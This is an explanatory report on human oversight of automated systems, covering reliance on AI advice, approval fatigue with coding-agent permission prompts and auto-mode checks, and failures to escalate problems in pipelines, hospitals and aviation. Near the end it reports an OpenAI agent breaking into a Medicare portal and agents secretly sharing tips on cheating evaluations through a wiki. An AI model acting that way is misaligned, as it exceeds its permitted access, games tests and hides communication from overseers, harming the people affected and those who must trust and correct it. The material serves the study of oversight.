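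Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All of them knew that the specialist had been told to judge how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI, so using it well should have counted in their favour. Workers whose reliance was visible still switched less often than those whose reliance was private (26.2% of cases compared with 30.5%) and were less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%). They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at telling which suggestions to accept.

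Workers lost about six correct answers for every ten suggestions they turned down because their use of AI was visible. Telling another group that the specialist already knew of their good record on the platform did not help. Workers could also choose which quality their public feedback would mention, and more than twice as many chose confidence in their own judgment when they knew the feedback would also reveal their use of AI. Almog infers that they feared heavy use of the AI would suggest they lacked this confidence.

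That fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, and paid them according to the accuracy of the person they were paired with. On average, they marked a worker down slightly more for accepting three additional suggestions than for one wrong answer. Part of this penalty could be sensible, since a worker who reached the same score with less help may be better at the task. But the penalty gave anyone who wanted a good rating a reason to reject suggestions that were probably right.

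People also follow AI recommendations less when they know someone will see how much they rely on them, even if this doesn't affect their pay. In the online experiment in Almog's *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), 220 people classified 50 blurred images with AI suggestions that they knew were 85% accurate. Everyone then had a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half of them knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with other people's. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, this group switched 72% of the time, compared with 79% for the others, and their final accuracy was 78.2% instead of 80.9%. In this group, 42 out of 110 people felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 in the other group. An exploratory analysis found the effect mainly among participants from ethnic minorities,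 but those groups were small.

In both experiments, participants rejected the AI by keeping an answer they had already given, so inertia also favoured rejection. But inertia was the same whether or not anyone was watching, so it can't explain the difference between those conditions. At the chemical plant, the program's choice is the default, and the same worry about appearances would lead the operator to override it more often, including on nights when it is right.

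Fear of blame can therefore lead an operator to accept recommendations or to override them, depending on what other people see. If her manager hears about the program only after an accident, she is safer having followed it. If he gets a monthly report showing that she accepted 99% of its recommendations, she may start rejecting a few to look useful. In both cases she is protecting her reputation, whether or not the thermometers disagree.

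Almog contrasts his results with a study by Grimon and Mills, in which child-protection workers made better decisions with an algorithm when choosing whether to send an investigator to a family after someone had reported a concern. Their managers had encouraged them to consult the algorithm in team meetings, and Almog suggests that this open encouragement reduced the stigma of relying on it. The workers had also learned in training that the algorithm used the family's background but not what the caller had said, so they knew where their own knowledge could improve on it. The training could explain the improvement just as well, because it gave the workers the kind of knowledge that the most accurate bail judges seem to have had.

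## What happens when one person must approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions?

A person who must approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions approves nearly all of them, usually with good reason, and is likely to miss the rare one they should refuse. In the largest test so far, 86% of people who were approving a coding agent's commands one at a time approved a clearly dangerous one. Approval fatigue explains only part of this, because most people who were shown the dangerous command early in their session approved it too.

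### How an agent asks

A coding agent works in a loop. The language model proposes an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The program around it carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next proposal. Permission prompts come between the proposal and the action. In Claude Code, steps that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without a prompt. Under the original settings, the program stops before running a command and shows it to the user. The user can allow it, tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind, or refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that after a refusal, the agent may look for another way to proceed.

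Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Most of the commands are probably safe, so their 97% approval rate isn't in itself evidence of carelessness. The other 3% doesn't show that they are watching for danger either. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be thirty refusals for every dangerous command, so most refusals would have some other cause. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

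Skimming the prompts can be sensible, as it can be for the plant operator to skip a five-minute check when her program is almost never wrong. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a dangerous command takes ten hours to repair. Catching every dangerous prompt would save an average of 36 seconds per prompt, so spending ten seconds reading each one is worthwhile only for a user who catches more than about 28% of the dangerous ones. The calculation changes if the damage falls on somebody else, such as the customers whose records are in the database.

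The 97% also excludes prompts that users have turned off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Reports of harm can't show how often things go wrong with or without prompts, but these suggest that frequent prompts cause some harm by leading people to turn them off.

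### One dangerous command

The planted-error test that Willison described comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The dangerous command appeared only in the text of one prompt, so approving it did no harm.

The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic then compared them with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second language model checks proposed actions against a set of rules and what the user has asked for. This automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

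| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic reports the 800 and the 6, and the other two numbers follow from the totals. If every command had needed to pass both the check and the tester, the number blocked would have risen only from 937 to 943. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, presumably because the missed ones looked less dangerous. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful commands, but this study didn't test that.

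Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

Fatigue can't explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early on, even if it caused the whole decline. If everyone had done as well as the early group, about 180 testers would have refused the command instead of 143. So with shorter sessions, most testers would still approve it. Some may have picked up the habit of approving in their ordinary work.

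Others may have thought that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people working on their own projects would know better which commands belonged there. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic's text describes them as professional testers, while a chart caption reproduced by Willison describes them as developers.

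Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in a favorable result. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked, which matters because a check that blocked everything would also have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. It let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

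These problems could narrow the gap between 14% and 89%, but they probably wouldn't close it, at least for commands as plainly dangerous as these. They also mean the comparison applies only to typical users. Anthropic itself wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, and a model graded the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic had already advised against replacing careful human review on high-stakes systems, where serious harm is most likely. If users followed that advice, manual approval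 would show a higher rate of harm even if both modes were equally safe.

The way sessions were flagged could also produce a gap. If manual and auto mode had the same number of sessions, and ten in each did serious harm, the two modes would be equally harmful. But if the safety system flagged 160 manual sessions and 415 auto mode sessions, including those ten in each, the share of flagged sessions that did serious harm would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode.

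No independent team seems to have repeated the tester study. Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but he points to the 11% of commands that the check missed and wants more independent evidence. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of the check on tasks that were deliberately unclear about how much the user had authorised. The check missed considerably more than 17% of the dangerous actions, largely because it didn't monitor file edits. They chose difficult cases, so their result doesn't estimate how often the check fails in ordinary work.

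### Plans and single commands

According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

A plan is easier to judge, because the user can compare it with what they wanted without knowing what each command does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly finds that the most common kind of approval prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the user the least information, while plans and line-by-line displays of a change give the most.

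However, the 39% doesn't measure vigilance, because a user may reject a sound plan after thinking of a better one, and changing course is easy before the work has begun. Researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan to learn whether people review plans more carefully. Approving a plan also doesn't determine which commands the agent will run to carry it out.

Reading a command carefully may not be enough, because its effect can depend on files that the prompt doesn't show, as with "python3 setup.py". *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that automated approvers can have the same difficulty. When a command was dangerous in one project and harmless in another, approvers that relied on its text blocked it in both.

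### What developers say and do

Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approve at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap that chance could easily explain. It seems that developers can be careful about the code an agent writes and still approve the commands it runs without close review.

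Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, but they still found the association after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported and come from volunteers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site.

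Records of actual decisions don't depend on people's own accounts of their behavior. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments on the code as they gained experience.

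Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation because comments fell as approvals rose. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the agents received updates during those seven months. Without a measure of code quality, we can't tell whether the reviewers grew careless or correctly noticed an improvement. Their approval rates were also far below 97%, so reviewing a finished change is evidently a different task from answering permission prompts.

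Making people check more may not solve the problem, since they may do the wrong checks. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied widely across tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people who checked a long record of an agent's actions missed small errors with large effects. Many of these people were making an effort, as were Manzey's students, who opened the right readings without taking in what they showed.

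### Rules written in advance

If people judge hundreds of separate actions badly, they might do better to make a few decisions beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea in August 2026 with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

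One group of 34 participants approved or refused each action. A second group of 35 first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. For the remaining 44, a model let some actions go ahead and referred the rest to them.

People who decided on each action blocked 60% of the overreach, while those who wrote rules blocked 40%. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Almost all the required actions went ahead in every group.

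The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. That alone should have left them no worse off than the first group, who decided on everything. They did worse because they approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. At the first group's approval rate, their denials and their few "never" rules would together have blocked about 61% of the overreach.

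Yan's experiment doesn't show why the rule-writers approved more. Writing rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, or choosing "ask" may have made an action seem acceptable as long as the assistant asked. People who chose "never" for a kind of action also saw no prompts about it, which left more permissive people to answer those prompts. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the rule-writers also let through more overreach in total. Yan recruited 19 of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the gap was similar, at 25 points, when they are excluded.

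Not every approval was a mistake. Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as overreach, and some participants may have welcomed the help. All 31 rule-writers who were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm their flight said yes. But rule-writers also approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that matched something they had earlier said the assistant should never do.

The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants in its group and cut their prompts from 18 to 10, but they still blocked only 54% of the overreach. Reliably finding doubtful actions does little good if the person who reviews them then approves them. The check in Anthropic's study, by contrast, blocked commands itself.

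When people decided on every action, they blocked 60% of the overreach in Yan's study but caught only 14% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts in about 11 minutes, too few to test for fatigue. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount or recipient, whereas a coding agent shows the command. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants had frequent reasons to refuse, while each of Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command.

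The overreach was also milder than a dangerous command, which should have made people less inclined to refuse it. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. An experiment could isolate the effect of wording by planting the same dangerous command in everyone's long coding session and adding plain-language descriptions to only some people's prompts.

### From asking to automated checking

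When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it described asking for approval as "a safe default" (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that on 14 August 2026 auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would also default to auto mode the next week.

Anthropic's *Release notes* describe features that let Claude do more than write code in these apps, such as send email, manage a calendar and edit documents. But the data behind the August decision cover only Claude Code, and users of the other apps may resemble Yan's participants more than software testers. If they also see plain-language prompts, the human review that Anthropic is replacing may work better than it did in the tester study. It is unclear whether the automated check would still do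 better for these users.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the user no longer decides on most actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, and an automated check decides on most other actions. If the check blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. Users can also add rules for the check, list trusted systems, inspect the finished work, or switch auto mode off. Because defaults strongly influence choices, many users who wouldn't have chosen auto mode will probably keep it.

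Some decisions remain with the user because a mistake would be hard to undo. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that Claude still asks before certain costly or irreversible actions in the browser, such as making a purchase or sharing personal data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, which also requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email.

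*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while the agents work, because reviewing only the results doesn't reliably catch errors. The tester study suggests that single-command prompts are a poor way to do this, but the user still has information that an automated check lacks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its earlier tests, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user would know this, but after such a mistake the action goes ahead without a prompt.

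## Why do people who notice a problem often fail to escalate it?

Many people who notice a problem keep it to themselves because saying nothing requires no action, while escalating takes effort, may annoy someone senior and may achieve nothing. Escalation can also fail when people do speak up. After a pipeline ruptured in Michigan one evening in 2010, control-room staff consulted colleagues and managers several times the next morning, and none of them corrected the staff's mistake.

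If the operator at the chemical plant sees the gap between her thermometers and doesn't call the shift engineer, he never learns of it and the reactor keeps running, so silence is a default in the strict sense. On the earlier figures, calling him was better than leaving the feed alone once the chance of a hot spot passed about 1%. That assumed he always acts on a call, nobody else would call him, and the only drawback of calling is 0.2 hours of lost production.

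To relax those assumptions, let *p* be the chance of a hot spot, *L* the loss it would cause and *k* the cost of the call. Let *r* be the chance that the engineer acts on what she tells him, and *s* the chance that somebody else will alert him anyway. Ringing him is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × (1 − *s*) × *L* > *k*.

Doubt about the signal lowers *p*, and a belief that nothing will change lowers *r*. Uncertainty about whose job it is raises *s*, and fear of blame or of wasting the engineer's time raises *k*. With *L* at 19 hours and *k* at 0.2, the threshold for ringing the engineer is 1%. Taken separately, each of three changes raises it: to about 2% if he acts on only half of such calls, to about 5% if she thinks there is an 80% chance that a colleague will ring him, and to about 11% if the call feels as bad to her as losing two hours of production. With all three together, the threshold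 is 2/(19 × 0.5 × 0.2), or 105%, so she would stay silent even if she were certain of the hot spot.

Some of that caution may be justified, since a second call adds little if a colleague has already called. Staying silent for fear of embarrassment is different, because it protects her but risks damage to the plant.

### Fear and futility

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought was important. Most gave more than one reason for staying silent.

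| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Concern about harming somebody else | 20% |
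| An unsupportive or unapproachable boss | 20% |

Milliken and colleagues call fear of being labeled, for example as a "complainer", the most common concern. More interviewees mentioned their own inexperience or low rank, but the researchers treat those as circumstances that make the feared consequences seem more likely. Interviewees worried more about the label's consequences than about the label itself. Coworkers might stop cooperating with the person, whose work would then suffer, and the poorer work would seem to confirm the label.

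Some interviewees had evidence for their belief that nothing would change, although that belief is also an easy excuse to offer afterwards. One knew that a colleague had already raised the same issue and that the boss had told the colleague not to expect any more. Silence also seemed to be widespread, since 26 of the 34 said that other employees knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it.

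These percentages probably overstate how hard it would be for an operator to report an odd reading. The volunteers knew the study was about speaking to superiors, and they mostly described problems that develop slowly, such as a colleague's poor performance or flawed procedures. Several who could not criticise the organisation said they could still discuss a specific task. The researchers also learned little about doubt, because they asked about issues that people already considered real and so would have missed cases where someone dismissed a warning as a false alarm.

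The management scholar Amy Edmondson studied what makes speaking up easier. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) defined *psychological safety* as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or asking for help. Among 51 teams at a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety did these things more. Her earlier *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) found higher recorded rates of drug errors in hospital units with better-regarded nurse managers, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report errors. A count of escalations is therefore as ambiguous as an override rate, since operators who never call the engineer may have few problems to report or may be afraid to report them.

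Teams that speak up without suffering for it may come to feel safe, so a survey alone can't show whether feeling safe leads people to speak up or the reverse. Later research by Morrison, See and Pan included a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers. Their main finding, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*, was that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was significantly smaller among people who saw their supervisor as open to input. People with little power are easier to punish and easier to ignore, so fear of punishment and a belief that speaking up is futile explain this result equally well.

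### Doubt and other people's silence

People who notice a problem may fail to report it because they doubt that it is serious, which is different from being unsure whose job it is to report it. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. When two other people in the room, working for the researchers, ignored the smoke, only 10% did. Someone reported it in three of the eight groups made up of three ordinary students. The students who did not report the smoke had generally noticed it but decided it was something harmless, such as steam.

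In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had each participant hear another person apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Among those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four were. Participants who thought others were listening presumably expected somebody else to deal with it. Other people's calm can't explain the difference, because participants couldn't see how anyone else was reacting.

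Unclear responsibility matters less if enough people are listening. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of seeking help, there would be an 84% chance that at least one did, about the same as for a person alone. The smoke experiment is more worrying because groups did much worse than this kind of calculation predicts. If three students each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, there would be a 98% chance that at least one did, but somebody reported it in only three groups in eight. People who can see one another may take each other's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong, so adding more people won't necessarily help.

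### The pipeline at Marshall

On 25 July 2010, a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and spilled about 843,000 gallons of crude oil. Staff in the company's control room in Edmonton, Alberta, did not realise this for more than 17 hours. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces their decisions almost minute by minute.

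The pipe broke at 5:58 p.m., while an operator was shutting the line down for a planned ten hours. Three alarms appeared almost at once, and several more followed within five minutes. One came from the leak-detection software, which had detected much more oil entering the line than leaving it. The analyst who interpreted the software's alarms attributed the alarm to *column separation*, a bubble of vapour in a pipe that isn't completely full. The leak alarm then cleared, which reassured the operator, but such alarms clear after any shutdown because the oil stops moving.

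Column separation, a gap in the oil inside a pipeline, looks like a rupture at first. In both cases the pressure is low and less oil comes out than goes in, because the missing oil is either filling the gap or leaking away. Continued pumping should distinguish them, since a gap eventually fills and the pressure recovers. Under Enbridge's procedures, staff had to shut the line down if they couldn't restore the column within ten minutes.

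The next shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. Its shift lead later told investigators that nobody had mentioned the evening's leak alarm to him, and Enbridge did not require a written record at shift changes. By 4:24 the operator had received three more leak alarms, and there was almost no pressure beyond the Marshall pumping station. He told a second shift lead that the line had been running like this for ten minutes. That shift lead and another analyst told him to keep pumping.

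A colleague then mentioned a draft procedure under which the ten minutes would begin only after the pipe had had time to fill, which one of the shift leads estimated would take about 20 minutes. Even the draft would have required them to stop half an hour after the restart, but they kept going for 59 minutes. By then the operator was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour, while the terminal at the far end had received only 71,000 gallons in total.

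The operator had considered a leak. During the restart he told the terminal that the line must have drained, "or else I'm leaking". At 6:35 a.m. a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor, who said they could treat the alarms as a leak or as column separation. The analyst called the leak alarm "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular, because the staff had inferred the separation from the alarms and the low pressure, which a leak would have explained just as well. The supervisor told them to try again.

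The terminal's operator also suspected a leak. He told investigators that he had said so to both shift leads and the analyst, that the analyst dismissed the idea, and that he had other things to deal with and let it drop. The second restart began at 7:20 and lasted 32 minutes, during which the pressure at Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch. As his shift ended, the pipeline operator told staff at the terminal that it looked like a leak and that "something about this feels wrong".

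On the following shift, an operator reviewed the data, saw the large pressure drop from the evening before and told his shift lead. At 10:16 the control room asked a regional manager whether to send somebody to walk the line near Marshall. He said he didn't think so, partly because nobody had phoned to report oil, and he was willing to let them start the line a third time. Residents had been calling the emergency services about a smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but firefighters had found no source and nobody had told Enbridge. At 11:17 a worker from a gas company called the control room directly, and the staff began closing valves within a minute.

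The two restarts pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the total spill. If the oil flowed at a steady rate, stopping each restart after ten minutes would have kept more than 500,000 gallons out of the pipe.

Misdiagnosis explains this failure best. Default bias explains the restarts poorly, because the line was already off and leaving it off required no action. Enbridge had deliveries to make, which may have encouraged the staff to try again, but their discussions were about whether the alarms were real. They did share their worries. The operator told his shift leads, a shift lead told the supervisor, and the next shift asked the regional manager. Each of them passed on the diagnosis along with the evidence, and each person who accepted the diagnosis made it look better supported, much as the calm students did in the smoke-filled room.

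The ten-minute rule should have worked even without a correct diagnosis, because it required a shutdown whether the cause was a bubble or a break. The NTSB blamed inadequate training, and better training might have improved the diagnosis. But the NTSB's chair, quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB*, also said the staff had "failed to follow their own shutdown procedures through three shifts". Canada's National Energy Board likewise found that Enbridge had not followed approved procedures. The staff used their judgment about whether to follow a rule that was meant to replace it.

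### Delayed calls on hospital wards

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, a group with intensive-care skills that ward staff can call when a patient deteriorates. The criteria for calling are mostly simple limits on signs such as breathing rate, pulse and blood pressure, so a nurse can call without knowing what is wrong.

Hospital staff often don't call the medical emergency team for patients who meet the criteria for a call. *Introduction of the Medical Emergency Team (MET) System* (Hillman and colleagues, 2005), a trial in 23 Australian hospitals, found that staff at the hospitals with teams had called them for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. When staff do call, they are often late. *Delayed Medical Emergency Team Calls and Associated Outcomes* (Boniatti and colleagues, 2014) found delays of more than 30 minutes for 21% of patients at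 a Brazilian hospital. *Delayed Rapid Response Team Activation* (Barwise and colleagues, 2016) found delays of more than an hour for 57% at an American hospital. The American study used a longer cutoff and still found more delay, so the gap must come from differences between the hospitals or in how the researchers identified the warning signs.

In *What Stops Hospital Clinical Staff from Following Protocols?*, Shearer and colleagues (2012) looked for unstable patients across an Australian health service and found that 42% had not received the response the protocol required. Yet 69% of the staff knew that their patient met the protocol's criteria, and 76% were quite or very concerned. In interviews, staff gave mainly social and cultural reasons for not calling for help.

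One reason is that hospital nurses customarily ask the patient's own doctors first. Jones and colleagues (2006) surveyed 351 nurses for *Nurses' Attitudes to a Medical Emergency Team Service in a Teaching Hospital*, and 72% said they would call the covering doctor before the medical emergency team, although hospital policy was to call the team. Only 10% said they held back because they feared someone would think the patient wasn't sick enough, and 2% because they feared criticism of their own care. Going by these answers, the usual chain of command delayed more calls than fear did, though nurses may have been reluctant to admit fear.

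Incentives therefore explain the hospital delays better than misdiagnosis does, if incentives include colleagues' expectations as well as formal rewards and penalties. A nurse who bypasses the covering doctor has to work with that doctor the next day. Default bias may also contribute, since a patient stays under ordinary ward care until somebody calls for help, but none of these studies varied the default, so they can't show how much it contributes.

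Some of the delays may also have been reasonable. A covering doctor can treat many of these patients, and a reading outside the limits may be normal for someone with a chronic illness. In the Brazilian study, 62% of patients whose calls were late died within 30 days, compared with 42% of the rest, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Hillman and colleagues' trial found no significant reduction in its combined measure of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. But staff made so few calls for the patients who needed them that the trial was a weak test of what prompt calling could achieve.

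### Landing from an unstable approach

Airlines require an approach to be *stable* by a set height, often 1,000 feet. The aircraft must by then be on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land. If it isn't, policy normally requires a *go-around*, in which the crew abandon the landing, climb away and try again. At many airlines either pilot may call for one, so a junior pilot doesn't need to persuade the captain first.

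Crews almost never comply with the policy of going around (abandoning the landing) when an approach is unstable. In their final report for the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), Blajev and Curtis estimate that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue about 97% of these to a landing. At those rates, a pilot who flew 400 approaches a year would have about 15 unstable ones and would go around from one only about once every two years.

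A crew that continues an unstable approach usually lands safely, so crews come to think the criteria are too strict. Blajev and Curtis report that pilots regard the go-around policy as unrealistic and that managers do little to enforce it. Going around also uses fuel and delays the passengers, and about one in ten reported go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits.

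Some of the approaches in the 97% would have been only slightly outside the limits, and landing may have been less risky than going around, so continuing was not always a bad decision. But a pilot learns little about a rare accident from a few hundred uneventful landings. If continuing led to an accident once in 100,000 unstable approaches, a pilot who continued 15 a year for 40 years would have about a 99.4% chance of never seeing the accident that the policy is meant to prevent.

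Incentives and experience best explain why pilots continue unstable approaches, but default bias is a more plausible explanation here than in the other two settings. The aircraft is descending towards the runway, and if neither pilot speaks, it will probably land. A go-around means changing the plan within seconds, and in White and colleagues' donation experiments, people were much more likely to keep a default when they had only two seconds to decide. A simulator study could test this by requiring some crews to go around unless one pilot confirmed at 1,000 feet that the approach was stable. Crews who knew the approach was unstable but thought landing was worth the risk would presumably confirm anyway.

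### Waiting to be sure at OpenAI

In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent, which someone had asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 29 days later.

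Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The reported testimony doesn't identify who decided to wait, and Kwon had an obvious interest in giving an innocent explanation.

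If his account is right, OpenAI delayed the report because it was unsure of the details and took a narrow view of who needed to know. The security team had already recorded the breach, so the open questions were presumably about its extent. If OpenAI had reported sooner, Services Australia could have helped answer those questions from its own logs and taken the portal offline in the meantime.

The Australian government then did much the same. OpenAI had emailed an address for public tip-offs, and nobody noticed the message until the next afternoon. Services Australia's cybersecurity team confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident low-impact and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September. When a ministerial adviser asked whether the agency had involved the institute, its head of cybersecurity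 replied that the agency had first focused on verification, mitigation and searching for further harm. Checking first is sensible when a false alarm would do a lot of damage, but an early message marked "unconfirmed" would have done little damage in this case.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify those affected before it fully understood an incident. The company had alerted the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. He credited this to new real-time monitoring, so the faster report doesn't show that attitudes to disclosure had changed.

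Incentives are harder to rule out in another OpenAI case. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how a swarm of the company's agents used a largely dormant programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in evaluations. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees and said that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such incidents. If the employees' account is true, they were sure there was a problem and stayed silent out of fear or loyalty.

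OpenAI's legal duty to report also differed by jurisdiction. Nolan writes that no US law required the company to disclose such incidents, while the EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. In the United States, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story.

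## Should a system wait for approval or act unless stopped?

People who notice a problem often say nothing, so a designer has to decide what the system does when nobody answers. Waiting for approval is better when a harmful action would do far more damage than a delay, provided somebody is there to answer and can judge the request. Acting unless stopped is better when the delay itself does the damage. Researchers have rarely compared the two with everything else held equal, so much of the evidence is about how one or the other fails.

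### Where the default changes

The engineer Thomas Sheridan described ten levels of control, from a machine that offers no help to one that ignores its supervisor. Dekker and Woods reproduce his list in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a 1999 study of air traffic control. The right-hand column of the table adds what happens at each level if the supervisor does nothing.

| Level | What the machine does | If the supervisor does nothing |
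|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the supervisor | Action |
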